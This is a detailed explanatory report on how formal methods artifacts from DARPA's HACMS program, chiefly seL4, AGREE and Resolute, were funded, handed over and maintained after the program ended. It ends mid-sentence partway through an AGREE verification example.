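# What happens to formal methods artifacts after government research programs end

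## What is a formal methods artifact, and when has one survived?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what software or hardware must do and proving that it does so. Several American agencies have funded research on them for spacecraft, flight control, secure communications and medical devices, according to *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, an undated briefing from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research funder of the US Department of Defense. DARPA pays for such work through programs that end after a few years. Formal methods artifacts are what remains, mostly files, including specifications, models, machine-checked proofs, verified programs and the tools used to make them.

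The best-known government research program in formal methods is DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which produced hack-resistant software for a small drone and a helicopter. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) will have to decide whether and how to maintain the work from its Safeguarded AI programme when the programme ends, as planned, in late 2027.

### One small function and its artifacts

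Suppose a drone receives radio messages in fragments, and a function called put copies each fragment into a buffer. The buffer is a reserved 64-byte stretch of memory starting at address b. Each fragment comes with a length m and an offset o, which is its starting position in the buffer. If o + m ≤ 64, the function writes the m bytes to addresses b + o through b + o + m − 1. Otherwise it writes nothing. Code that reads in outside data like this is part of a parser, and according to DARPA, roughly 80 percent of publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities relate to parsing.

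The first artifact is a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. A specification for `put` could require that, for every o, m and fragment content, the function writes only to addresses a where b ≤ a < b + 64. This is a weak safety property, because a function that never writes anything also satisfies it. A fuller specification would also require that, when o + m ≤ 64, the buffer afterwards holds the fragment's bytes in the right places.

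The proof of the safety property is short. Every write goes to an address b + o + k, where 0 ≤ k < m. Since o is also at least 0, the address is at least b. The test has already ensured that o + m is at most 64, and k < m, so the address is less than b + 64.

This argument relies on a model, a formal description of the thing that the proof is about. The model treats o and m as ordinary whole numbers, but on a 32-bit processor a sum that reaches 2³² wraps round to zero. An attacker can send o = 2³² − 4 and m = 8. The processor computes their sum as 4, the test passes, and the first four bytes land just before the buffer. The proof contains no mistake, but its model does not match the drone's processor. With a model of 32-bit arithmetic the proof fails, and the programmer has to change the test, for instance to m ≤ 64 and o ≤ 64 − m, where nothing can wrap. Models can also describe whole components,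 such as a radio or a motor, and engineers collect reusable ones in model libraries to build descriptions of larger systems.

Once the proof is complete for the real code on a realistic model, `put` is a verified program. The software that made this possible is also an artifact. It may be a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean, or Rocq (formerly Coq), in which people write proofs for a machine to check, or it may be a tool that generates the code. DaeDaLus, for example, generates memory-safe parsers from a description of a data format. It is listed among the open-source tools on a web page also titled DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*.

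In *QED at Large*, a survey of how people engineer large proofs, Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020) follow much the same steps for a function that matches text against a pattern. They define matching with a handful of rules, encode the rules in Coq, write the function with its proof, and extract executable code. They acknowledge that their rules might be wrong and guard against this by connecting the function to an existing Coq theory of the same subject, so even this textbook example depends on a library that somebody else has to maintain.

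Real artifacts are far bigger. CompCert, a verified C compiler, began as about 35,000 lines of Coq. Ringer and colleagues count 13 percent of those lines as the compiler's functionality and 87 percent as specifications and proofs. The first correctness proofs for the seL4 operating system kernel took around 20 person-years, and by 2014 its specifications and proof scripts had reached 480,000 lines. *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (2020) gives a figure of more than a million lines.

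### What a proof depends on

A proof connects a particular specification to particular code, and a change to either can invalidate it. If the drone's designers enlarge the buffer to 128 bytes, or decide that put should accept the part of an overlong fragment that fits, someone must revisit the proof. *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* describes maintaining a verified program as keeping the program, its specification and its proofs up to date together. This proof maintenance has no counterpart in ordinary software, where a programmer who changes a line only has to run the tests.

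The proof assistant is the less obvious dependency. In the systems that Ringer and colleagues survey, a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof object, so readers need not trust the people or the automation that produced it. But the proof's authors usually keep a script, a list of instructions from which the proof assistant builds that object. A script for put might cite a library lemma about inequalities and leave the remaining arithmetic to an automatic procedure. If the next release renames the lemma or changes the procedure, the script can fail partway through. The theorem is still true, but nobody can check it with the new version until someone fixes the script.

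Tool builders can reduce this problem. *The Dafny Integrated Development Environment* (2014) reports that Why3, a verification system that passes proof tasks to several automatic solvers, records what each proof depends on, and that this kept more than 100 program proofs valid automatically for over two years. Two years is shorter than a typical research program and much shorter than the service life of a helicopter. A later section covers why proofs break and how much work it takes to repair them.

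### How a time-limited program works

A DARPA program starts with a program manager, who proposes it and then runs it. Fisher, who conceived HACMS and was its first manager, describes the process in *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021). The manager presents the idea to the agency's leadership for thirty minutes and discusses it with them for another thirty. If the idea is approved, DARPA issues a public call for proposals, the Broad Agency Announcement. The manager chooses among the bids with a panel of government experts. The winning organisations and people, which DARPA calls performers, do the research in phases, working towards milestones the manager set in advance. Demonstrations show whether the technology does what the performers promised.

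A program manager's time at DARPA is also limited. Fisher gives six years as the maximum, and DARPA's *Program Managers* page says that managers typically serve less than five. Fisher herself left halfway through HACMS, which ran for four and a half years, so someone else had to find adopters for the results of the program she had designed.

DARPA uses the term "transition" for passing results to a military service, another agency or a company that will use them. According to *Innovation at DARPA* (DARPA, 2016), program managers have the main responsibility for transition, with some help from a support office. Matt Hepburn, a program manager quoted there, estimates that it can take five or ten years. A manager who stays for four or five years will often have left before it is complete.

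GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) that DARPA treats transition as a secondary priority and offers its managers little training in it. GAO also tried to determine how many of the 150 programs completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014 had transitioned successfully, but gave up because DARPA defined and assessed the outcomes inconsistently.

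It is harder to tell from official documents whether anyone budgets for upkeep after the last phase. DARPA writes that all its programs have a "set, limited lifespan". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) adds that the agency generally funds a project just long enough to determine its feasibility, typically three to five years. According to the same report, 15 percent of DARPA's money in fiscal year 2021 went to basic research, 39 percent to applied research, 44 percent to advanced technology development, and the small remainder to management support, such as salaries, travel and office space. DARPA's money does not fall under the Defense Department's separate budget code for developing systems already in operation. Fisher's list of the standard questions that every proposed program must answer covers cost, duration and the "final exams",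 but not who will look after the results.

None of this is a rule against maintenance. I infer from these funding categories and fixed end dates that there is no maintenance budget by default, and I think the inference would need little more support to be safe.

 

A program manager can pay for upkeep while the program runs, and a later program can pay for more work on the same tools. DARPA has funded several follow-ons to HACMS. Its web page on formal methods, last updated in April 2025, lists a "sustainable ecosystem" of tools under future plans.

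### Five outcomes

The categories of success on DARPA's form for recording transitions, *Transition Assistance Summary Rpt Template 090320* (2024), include continued funding by another government agency, use by soldiers in the field, a place in a military service's regular acquisition budget, and commercial sale. According to the form, the money for field use typically comes from an "entity aside from DARPA". These categories record a handover, but survival has to be defined in different terms because it must hold year after year.

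| Outcome | Meaning | What an outsider would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | An organisation that did not build the artifact uses it, and pays or works to keep it running | Fixes or money from outside the original team; a current version that builds; a product or service that relies on it |
| Sustained by successor funding | Later research grants or contracts pay for most of the upkeep | Releases that follow the rhythm of grants; replies from the original team; dependents that are mostly related research projects |
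| Kept by volunteers | People whom no one pays for it keep the artifact working | Irregular releases; repairs after a new version of the proof assistant; replies from one or two people |
| Dormant | Anyone can still download it, but it has had no releases or maintenance for years | An old last release; a build that needs equally old software; unanswered issues |
| Lost | No one can obtain it, or only in a form that no one can run or check | Dead links; a published paper about a proof whose files are missing |

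Each artifact has its own outcome, so a single project can have several. A drone maker might copy a project's code into its product and never look at the proof again. The code is then adopted and the proof dormant, and after the first edit to the code, the old proof no longer covers the version running on the drone. It also matters whether an artifact has a steward, a person or body that has accepted responsibility for its upkeep. Stewards can be volunteers, companies or foundations.

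The boundary between adoption and successor funding is the hardest to draw. An army laboratory has adopted a tool if it relies on the tool for its own work and pays to keep it running. If the laboratory instead pays the original performer to extend the tool for another study, the tool still depends on research money, even if DARPA records a transition.

### Why the signs mislead

The date of the last release is the easiest sign of survival to find and probably the most overrated. A small, finished tool may need few changes, and the specification of put could go unchanged for a decade and still be correct. Frequent changes can be just as misleading, because automated updates to version numbers produce them whether or not anyone uses the software.

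Trying to build the artifact is a better test, but the result depends on which tool versions one uses. A proof that fails under this year's proof assistant may check under the version it was written for. The repair might be as small as updating one lemma's name, or it might take months. A successful build also doesn't show that the system is secure. The first proof about put, which uses ordinary whole numbers, would continue to check while the drone remained open to attack.

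Public issue trackers show how maintainers respond to people who report faults publicly. Paying customers may report faults by telephone or under a support contract, so a well-maintained tool can look neglected from outside. An empty tracker could mean that the software has no faults or no users. A prompt, friendly reply doesn't prove that the fault was repaired.

A count of the outside projects that use an artifact is too high if it includes student exercises and abandoned copies. It can also miss companies that keep their code private or have pasted the artifact into their own systems without a link back.

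Who pays to maintain an artifact is the most informative sign of whether it has survived, but also the sign outsiders can observe least often. A grant named in a paper's acknowledgements may have funded new research while someone maintained the tool in their spare time. A firm may assign an engineer to a tool without announcing it.

All of these signs are weakest for military use. DARPA states that the HACMS tools have "transitioned to parts of the U.S. government, and defense and commercial industries", but leaves most of the users unnamed. Secrecy and poor record-keeping are both plausible reasons. In a separate review of the Defense Department's transition programs, GAO found that most do not track projects after the handover, so the department may not know what became of a given tool. GAO later recommended that DARPA publish more technical data on its completed programs, but the Defense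 Department refused, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. An official claim of transition that names no user is therefore evidence that a handover took place. It doesn't show whether anyone still runs the software, and neither does an inactive repository.

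## What did HACMS build, and what did it hand over?

HACMS started in August 2012 and finished in April 2017, after three phases of 18 months each. John Launchbury and Raymond Richards managed it after Fisher left. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), DARPA was willing to fund HACMS largely because two existing artifacts, the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler, gave the agency some confidence that verified software of a useful size was possible.

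Press reports give different figures for the program's cost. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013), part of the agency's budget submission to Congress, lists $8.3 million for fiscal year 2012 and requests of $16.1 million for 2013 and $23.1 million for 2014. These amounts total about $47.5 million and cover a little less than half of the program's life, so the full cost was probably much higher.

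DARPA's slides *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012) describe a plan for five kinds of performer. Vehicle experts would supply the military platforms. Other groups would build operating system components, build control software, and integrate the tools and components. A red team of professional hackers working for the program would attack the results. DARPA wanted at least "Government Purpose Rights" to the software and its source code, and bidders who offered proprietary software had to explain how the government could still reach its goals, including transition. Those terms protect the government's access to an artifact, but they don't fund its maintenance.

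The performers formed an Air Team and a Ground Team. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, wrote the Air Team's final report. Its partners were Boeing, the University of Minnesota, the software research company Galois, and Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group that created seL4. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* page, named after the Air Team's project, gives the team's budget as $18 million.

### From the quadcopter to the helicopter

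The Air Team's quadcopter was a commercial model with open-source software, so every researcher on the program could read and change the code. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a helicopter with room for two pilots that can also fly without them. Only Boeing's engineers had access to its software. Researchers therefore developed their techniques on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers applied them to the helicopter.

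The original quadcopter's software was one undivided block, with no real-time operating system and no security. In Phase 1 the team gave the quadcopter a slightly more powerful processor and began replacing the code piece by piece. Galois created a language called Ivory for this work. Ivory generates C but leaves out the features of C that most often lead to memory errors, such as pointer arithmetic. It also makes an array's length part of its type. An index into a 64-byte array can only take values from 0 to 63, so a version of `put` that used such an index could not write outside its buffer.

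Ivory did not cover the code that connects tasks running at the same time, so programmers had to write it by hand in C. Galois built a second language, Tower, to generate that code. According to Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), building Tower took about four engineer-months and 3,000 lines of code. The rebuilt aircraft, the SMACCMCopter, had almost all the functions of the original, including about 80 percent of its navigation between GPS waypoints.

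DARPA states that the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines "with formal methods", and Fisher and colleagues call the same lines "high-assurance code". For the flight code, the main guarantee was memory safety, which came from Ivory. Neither quoted phrase means that the team proved every line correct. seL4's 480,000 lines of proof cover only about 10,000 lines of C, and at that ratio the quadcopter's 80,000 lines would have needed nearly four million lines of proof.

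In Phase 2 the team changed the quadcopter to resemble the helicopter more closely, giving it a flight computer to keep it stable and a mission computer to talk to the ground station. The mission computer ran the seL4 kernel, which kept two partitions of the system separate. One held the security-critical code. The other held Linux and an unverified camera application, standing in for the old software that any real vehicle contains. Boeing arranged the Little Bird's software in a similar way, so it didn't have to rewrite everything. Fisher and colleagues compare this approach to strengthening an existing building against earthquakes.

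Some techniques reached the Little Bird helicopter before the quadcopter. Trustworthy Systems had seL4 running on the Little Bird's platform by March 2014, and the helicopter flew with it in July 2015. The group reports adding an seL4 mission board to the quadcopter for a demonstration in August 2015. Boeing therefore did more than receive finished results, which may help explain why the helicopter flew 18 months ahead of schedule.

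In Phase 3, Ivory-generated software replaced the outer loops of the Little Bird's flight-control laws, and the team added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other software if the aircraft is about to leave a set area.

HRL, a research laboratory, led the Ground Team, which included the US Army's vehicle research centre, TARDEC. The team worked on a small Army robot and a self-driving heavy equipment transporter, and developed a set of tools that let non-experts combine software of different assurance levels. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Starting 2017 off strong* (2017), all four vehicles ran seL4 by the end of the program. Only the quadcopter's software was written from scratch.

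### The red-team tests

The 2012 slides define a successful attack as running the attacker's own code, making sensors deliver false values, or preventing users from achieving their mission. The red team had the full source code and documentation. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the team also took part in design meetings. The program assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers could not physically reach the vehicle.

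At the start, the red team had six weeks with the unmodified vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, instructed it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. DARPA reports that the team also quickly broke into the Little Bird's computer system and from there reached the flight-control computer.

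The red team spent another six weeks on the rebuilt quadcopter at the end of Phase 1 and could not break in. In Phase 2 it tested both aircraft, again for six weeks, and failed to break in remotely. The program then gave the team root access (full administrator rights) inside the Linux partition. The testers could run any code there, but they could not get out of the partition or disrupt the vehicle's operation. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter's Linux partition during flight. The attack destroyed the camera application, as expected, but the flight-critical functions kept running.

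Accounts of the helicopter's in-flight test are less consistent. DARPA's briefing describes the red team attacking the Little Bird from inside its partition while two test pilots were aboard. Fisher and colleagues mention a safety pilot who noticed no difference in handling, but the in-flight cyber-attack they describe was on the quadcopter. They also report a demonstration at the end of Phase 3 in which neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor an infected camera could make the Little Bird leave its permitted area. DARPA may mean that demonstration, since it places the flight with two pilots at the end of the program. The Little Bird's final demonstration was on 9 February 2017.

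These were demanding tests, because few real attackers get the source code, a seat in design meetings and administrator rights. But the quadcopter started with weak security, which Fisher and colleagues find unsurprising because its maker probably cared more about ensuring that somebody could always control it than about keeping strangers out. The contrast between the first test and the later ones is therefore weak evidence of how much HACMS would improve a system that already had reasonable security. A red team can also find nothing in six weeks and still have missed vulnerabilities, which is why the proofs matter.

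### What the teams proved

For the Phase 1 quadcopter, the Air Team proved three properties of the whole system:

- The software is memory safe.
- The aircraft drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication.
- Any authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the aircraft eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

The last property depends on the message arriving. An attacker who jams the radio can still cut off the operator without contradicting the proof.

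Much of the proof for the Little Bird helicopter was about a model of its mission software. Engineers wrote the model in AADL, a language for describing the architecture of embedded systems, and checked it with a tool called AGREE. AGREE attaches a contract to each component, stating what the component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. It then checks whether the contracts together imply a requirement on the whole system. One requirement was that the vehicle's input component receives a navigation command only if the ground station has level 4 control, on the scale used in the helicopter's communication protocol.

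The AGREE proofs needed what Rockwell Collins calls "strong assumptions". The model assumes that tasks do not interrupt one another and that the code that packs and unpacks messages between components is correct. Another tool, Trusted Build, generated the helicopter's software from the same AADL model, which made the software more likely to match the model. But the report defends Trusted Build by arguing that its transformations are simple enough for people to judge, which is weaker than a machine-checked proof. The `put` example went wrong at this same point, between the model and the machine.

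Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota also built Resolute, which produces assurance cases. These are structured arguments that can combine proofs with other evidence. The team used Resolute to argue that the quadcopter carries out only commands from an authorised ground station.

The strongest results were for the seL4 kernel. Its developers had already proved that the C code for one type of processor meets its specification. During HACMS they extended the kernel and its proof to support virtualisation on ARM processors, which lets a full operating system such as Linux run inside a partition. They specified the hardware unit that controls devices' direct access to memory, but left it out of the verification.

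The team also began a verified version for 64-bit Intel-type processors, but the program ended before the proof was finished. They had shown that the detailed design meets the abstract specification. The proof connecting that design to the C code still contained open assumptions, which the team hoped to close "after the project". HACMS also paid for work to make the proof easier to maintain. The team separated the parts that apply to every processor from the parts specific to one, so that later versions could reuse more of the work.

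eChronos, the small operating system on the quadcopter's flight computer, had weaker guarantees. Trustworthy Systems used model checking, an automatic search through a program's possible behaviours, to show that its C code has no undefined behaviour. The group proved its scheduler correct only on a model. eChronos runs on chips without memory protection, so it cannot isolate a faulty program as seL4 can.

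The team calculated that no seL4 operation would take longer than one millisecond on an older ARM processor. ARM had stopped publishing the details needed to repeat the analysis on its newer chips, including those on the HACMS aircraft. Rockwell Collins therefore warns that the limit may not hold on the newer chips.

Fisher and colleagues report proofs of functional correctness for the Little Bird's geofence and for the software that determines whether the helicopter is on the ground. Flight tests provided the evidence that the helicopter handled normally and that each complete vehicle, including its unverified Linux and camera software, could withstand an attack during flight.

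### What existed at the end

The first proof of the seL4 kernel dates from 2009, according to DARPA's 2012 slides, though some press reports credit HACMS with creating the kernel. HACMS paid to extend seL4 and provided two aircraft and two ground vehicles to run it on.

The table lists the main artifacts. The program's public accounts usually describe a licence only as "open source". Rockwell Collins states that the Air Team's analysis tools are available to other vehicle programs.

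| Artifact | Maker | Type | Licence or availability | Existed before HACMS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Trustworthy Systems | Verified operating system kernel, with specifications and proofs | Open source since July 2014 | Yes, with a proof from 2009 |
| CAmkES | Trustworthy Systems | Framework for building seL4 systems from components | Open source | Yes; HACMS funded a formal specification |
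| eChronos | Trustworthy Systems | Partly verified operating system for small processors | Open source since August 2015 | No |
| Ivory | Galois | Language that generates memory-safe C | Open source | No |
| Tower | Galois | Language for tasks and the communication between them | Open source | No |
| SMACCMPilot | Galois, with the Air Team | Flight-control software for the quadcopter | Open source | No |
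| AGREE | Rockwell Collins and University of Minnesota | Tool for verifying architecture models | Available to other vehicle programs | Probably, in a simpler form |
| Resolute | Rockwell Collins and University of Minnesota | Tool for building assurance cases | Available to other vehicle programs | No |
| Trusted Build | Air Team | Tool that generates system software from AADL models | Available to other vehicle programs | No |
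| Mixed-Assurance Software Toolchain | Ground Team, led by HRL | Tools for combining software of different assurance levels | Unclear | No |

It is unclear whether AGREE predates HACMS. Fisher and colleagues describe it as a product of the program, but Rockwell Collins describes adding features to a tool originally designed for systems whose components run synchronously.

Many of these artifacts depend on one another. SMACCMPilot requires Ivory and Tower, which require the Haskell compiler. Trusted Build requires AADL models and produces code for CAmkES and eChronos. Anyone who took over the quadcopter's software would also have had to maintain several research tools. seL4, AGREE and Resolute stayed in use longer than Ivory, Tower, SMACCMPilot and eChronos, and the next two sections describe what happened to them.

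### The transition claims

In Phase 3, HACMS researchers worked with several military programs on what they called transition studies, which covered small ground robots, kits that make military trucks drive themselves, control systems on ships, networked weapons, and satellites. Every study ended in a report on which HACMS technologies could benefit the system, which is still far from adopting them. Some studies also included a proof of concept on part of the system. Fisher and colleagues name the types of system, but not the programs responsible for them.

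DARPA later made a stronger claim, that it had "successfully applied" the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, but it named no satellite, operator or truck unit. The truck claim may well refer to the Ground Team's own transporter or to the Phase 3 study, in which case it isn't evidence of another user.

Boeing and TARDEC are the two organisations named as having HACMS technology on their vehicles, and both belonged to the program's teams. Rockwell Collins writes that the Air Team "transitioned" its technologies to the Little Bird, meaning it moved them from one of the program's test vehicles to another. The Little Bird was a research helicopter. DARPA calls it a proxy for the version that US special operations forces fly, and does not claim that those forces received the software. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2017 that industry was adopting seL4, but did not name a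 company.

They hoped military buyers would start to require proofs in their contracts. Companies would then have to learn formal methods to win the work, and could use the same skills on civilian products such as pacemakers. The closest thing to such a requirement was a clause in the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act, the US defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2019. According to Fisher, section 1657(c)(3) directed the Defense Department to study formal programming languages and other tools from "programs such as the HACMS program". The clause is evidence that Congress had noticed HACMS, but as she describes it, it required only a study and did not oblige anyone to buy or maintain the tools.

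In December 2023 DARPA gave HACMS its Game Changer award, for the program with the most impact ten years on. The award is therefore the sponsor's judgement of its own program. Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award* names the three former managers as the recipients. By then Fisher was director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, and Launchbury was chief scientist of Galois, a company he had founded and one of the program's performers. The lasting effects Galois lists include two of its own spin-outs, Tangram Flex and ExistX.

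## Which HACMS results stayed in use, and who has paid for them?

seL4 has done better than any other HACMS artifact. Its maintainers released version 16 in July 2026 and version 17 later that year, and a company founded by its proof engineers is still extending the proofs. AGREE, Resolute and the component framework CAmkES also outlived HACMS, because engineers carried all three into a later DARPA program. DARPA has paid for much of this work, though not all of it, and the group that created seL4 has twice lost a large part of its staff when its host cut funding.

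### Australian money, then American

The Australian government set up NICTA, an information technology research organisation, around 2003. In 2004 Gernot Heiser, Kevin Elphinstone and Gerwin Klein started a project to build a verified kernel that would be at most 10 percent slower than the fastest comparable kernels. They finished the first proof on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *History*. Over the next few years the group also proved that the kernel enforces its security rules and that the compiled binary behaves like the C code, so users no longer had to trust the compiler.

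NICTA's public budget supported both the code and the proofs, but it was not the only source of money. Heiser, who leads Trustworthy Systems, writes that he brought in millions of dollars a year from outside, and that the US Air Force's Asian research office paid for several projects. These details come from his blog, microkerneldude, mainly from *A Story of Betrayal* (2022), an unusually detailed and angry account of seL4's finances. Heiser maintains that everything factual in it is documented, but it is one side of a dispute with his former employer.

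seL4 was proprietary until July 2014, which hindered its adoption, according to the Foundation. NICTA and General Dynamics (2014), an American defence contractor that counted seL4 among its own products, then released it as open source. They released the proofs along with the code. This probably did more for seL4's survival than any later decision, because anyone who wants to change a verified kernel and keep it verified needs the existing proof to start from.

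From 2012 DARPA added its own money through HACMS, for both new kernel code and new proofs.

### The gap after HACMS

While HACMS was still running, the Australian government stopped funding NICTA and merged it into Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, the national science agency. Heiser dates the merger to July 2016, but the Trustworthy Systems group's website gives mid-2015.

Several of the group's projects, including HACMS, were due to end at about the same time. Heiser expected new contracts within a year or so and had saved money to cover the gap. He writes that CSIRO's managers took this money and then cited the coming drop in income as a reason for cuts. Many of the staff were on fixed-term positions because outside contracts had paid for them, so CSIRO could shrink the group by letting those positions expire. The core seL4 team lost more than a quarter of its people in about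 a year.

In April 2017 the director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office wrote to Data61 asking it not to cut the group's funding, but the letter had little effect. DARPA paid for some transition projects after HACMS, and by the second quarter of 2017 the group knew that several large new contracts were coming. The funding gap was therefore short, but the group could not rehire specialists as quickly as it had lost them, and one important project ran far behind schedule.

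Some of this problem came from the way programs like HACMS work, though Heiser blames CSIRO for all of it. DARPA was delighted with the results but still stopped paying on the planned date. A research group that depends on such programs needs either savings or a host willing to fund it between contracts.

Between 2017 and 2021, most of the money for research, development and community support came from DARPA and industry, according to *The seL4 Foundation*, a summary of Heiser's talk at the Australian open-source conference linux.conf.au. The summary also reports that few organisations outside defence took up seL4 in those years. The Australian Research Council, which CSIRO could not apply to, funded a project at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) on stopping programs from leaking information through the timing of their actions. The same grant paid for seL4's security proofs on RISC-V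 processors.

The US Air Force offered extra money for the timing project in 2019, and Heiser passed the grant to CSIRO, which had first refusal under an agreement. In late 2020 CSIRO accepted a second year's payment and then returned it. Heiser complained formally, and CSIRO dismissed the complaint. The sum may have been small, but the episode shows that a willing sponsor can do little when the host organisation no longer wants the work.

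### CSIRO withdraws in 2021

In May 2021 Data61 announced a new strategy centred on artificial intelligence. iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* reported that members of the seL4 group would move to AI projects or lose their jobs.

CSIRO gave several reasons for dropping the seL4 team. microkerneldude's *Dishonest and Contradictory* (2021) quotes a spokesperson who called formal methods a mature field that was "now well supported outside the organisation". Larry Marshall, CSIRO's chief executive, told a Senate committee that it was hard to build an Australian industry on seL4 because it was mature and open source. Sadler's *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped* reports the same argument from Marshall, who did not think a spin-out company was feasible in Australia.

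Heiser calls these statements contradictory, since CSIRO also told unions that it was leaving areas that lacked market demand or fell short in other ways. They are easier to reconcile than he allows, because foreign companies can support a technology that brings Australia little income, and a national agency may reasonably care about the difference. His objection to the word "mature" is stronger. In January 2022 his own slides still listed the kernel's boot code, its use of several processor cores, and the details of caches and memory-management hardware as unverified. CSIRO was right that others had begun to use seL4, but they did not yet have the staff to maintain its proofs.

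UNSW gave the seL4 research group six months of funding, according to iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*. One partner cancelled a project worth several million dollars after paying most of the money, and the other contracts moved to the university. In the slides for his conference talk, *The seL4 Foundation*, Heiser (2022) called the year a "near-death experience" and wrote that the group would have dispersed completely without UNSW.

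By his count, the team shrank from 38 people in January 2020 to 26 a year later and 22 in January 2022, so most of the losses came before CSIRO announced its decision. The leaders of the proof work had also left by then, in April 2021, to found Proofcraft, a company that sells formal verification. Other experts joined Kry10, which builds an operating system on seL4 for connected devices.

Of the people Heiser tracked, thirteen stayed, ten went to other organisations that work on seL4, and ten left seL4 altogether. The ten who continued elsewhere were unusual, because people who left Trustworthy Systems in earlier years had generally stopped contributing, according to Heiser. By 2021 there were companies that could pay people to continue after they left, and the open-source licence meant that neither those companies nor UNSW had to negotiate with CSIRO for the code.

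### Who pays for seL4 now?

Heiser and his colleagues had created the seL4 Foundation in April 2020, a year before the crisis, to make the kernel less dependent on one organisation. The seL4 Foundation operates under the Linux Foundation, and its founding members were CSIRO's Data61, UNSW and four companies. John Launchbury, the former HACMS manager, joined its first board, according to CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation*.

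The Foundation has never had enough money to replace a research group. In Heiser's comparison of the budgets available for seL4 in 2022, the Foundation had 4 percent of the total, the UNSW group had 15 percent, and a consortium of companies had 81 percent. The consortium was still forming, so most of the total was not yet in hand. Heiser proposed that the Foundation spend 39 percent of its budget on community support, 19 percent on development, and the rest on administration, computer systems and the Linux Foundation's charges.

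Heiser also said that the research group used to receive public money both to do research and to help others deploy the results. Under the new arrangement, he said, public money pays for research at UNSW, companies pay for deployment, and Proofcraft maintains the kernel's proofs.

Public money still pays for a great deal of this work. In 2022 the British government's National Cyber Security Centre agreed to fund work to make seL4 usable in more complex computers (UNSW, 2022). A research centre in the United Arab Emirates began collaborating with UNSW on phones and drones. By September 2025 Trustworthy Systems' *Our Partners and Sponsors* listed four current sponsors, all of them government bodies: DARPA, the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the British centre and Germany's Cyberagentur.

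The table separates the code from the proofs. The division is approximate, because many contracts covered both.

| Period | Who paid for the code | Who paid for the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2012 | The Australian government through NICTA; outside contracts | The same sources |
| 2012–2017 | DARPA through HACMS; NICTA, later CSIRO | The same sources |
| 2017 to early 2021 | DARPA, companies and CSIRO | Probably the same sources |
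| From May 2021 to the end of that year | UNSW; contracts that moved there from CSIRO | The Australian Research Council, for security proofs on RISC-V |
| Since 2022 | American, British and German agencies; companies, through membership fees and staff time | Proofcraft's mostly unnamed funders; DARPA, for one proof on 64-bit Arm processors |

The proofs have continued to grow since 2021. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reported in 2026 that Proofcraft had completed the set of security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors. Proofcraft also finished a RISC-V proof for a version of the kernel with mixed-criticality scheduling, which lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor safely. PROVERS, a current DARPA formal methods program, is paying to transfer that proof to 64-bit Arm. The announcements do not name anyone who paid for the completed proofs.

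There is better evidence of outside support for the code. By January 2022, people who had never worked for Trustworthy Systems were regularly proposing changes to seL4, and Heiser thought most of them were doing so as part of their jobs. If so, their employers had adopted the kernel. Outside support for the proofs is harder to establish, because one small company does most of the proof work and DARPA is one of its few known funders.

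Adopters still have to pay for their own upkeep. The seL4 Foundation's *Releases* says that the Foundation does not guarantee maintenance of old versions, and versions 16 and 17 both require changes to software that calls the kernel directly. Version 17 also fixed security problems, some of them reported by the AI company Anthropic, in parts of the kernel that the proofs do not cover. A manufacturer that stays on version 15 therefore has to apply those fixes itself or pay someone else to.

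### What AGREE and Resolute do

seL4 keeps components apart, but it cannot tell whether the designers connected them sensibly. An American certification scheme ran into this problem more than a decade ago. It published security requirements for separation kernels in 2007 and withdrew them in 2011, because a kernel that met them did not by itself make the larger system secure. AGREE and Resolute deal with that larger system.

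After HACMS, both tools went into DARPA's Cyber Assured Systems Engineering program (CASE). Brad Martin, a DARPA program manager, says CASE was meant to make the HACMS approach "repeatable, scalable, more incremental". His slides in *Secure, Adaptable, Resilient, and Capable Systems (SARC)* place AGREE at the top of a chain of proofs that runs down to the seL4 kernel. Rockwell Collins became part of Collins Aerospace, whose team worked with partners to combine the tools in a package called BriefCASE.

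*Model-Driven Development for the seL4 Microkernel Using the HAMR Framework* (Belt, Robby and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team used HAMR on a surveillance drone. A flight planner called UxAS turns an operator's request into a list of waypoints, and a waypoint manager passes these to the flight controller a few at a time. UxAS is open-source software from outside the project and could contain malicious code. The engineers did not want to rely on it, so they added a geofence monitor that checks the waypoints from UxAS before the waypoint manager receives them.

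The monitor has a contract written in AGREE's language. The monitor forwards a plan only if all the waypoints lie in permitted zones, none lies in a forbidden zone and none appears twice. If a plan breaks these rules, the monitor blocks it and raises an alert, and the waypoint manager switches to a stored plan for returning to base. The engineers can also set the alert to stay on after a single bad plan, in which case the monitor blocks every later plan.

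Suppose the waypoint manager's contract guarantees that it sends only waypoints from a plan it has received or from the stored plan. Let G₁ be the monitor's guarantee, G₂ the waypoint manager's guarantee, and A the assumption that the stored plan itself stays within the permitted zones. The requirement R is that the flight controller never receives a forbidden waypoint. In simplified form, AGREE checks that

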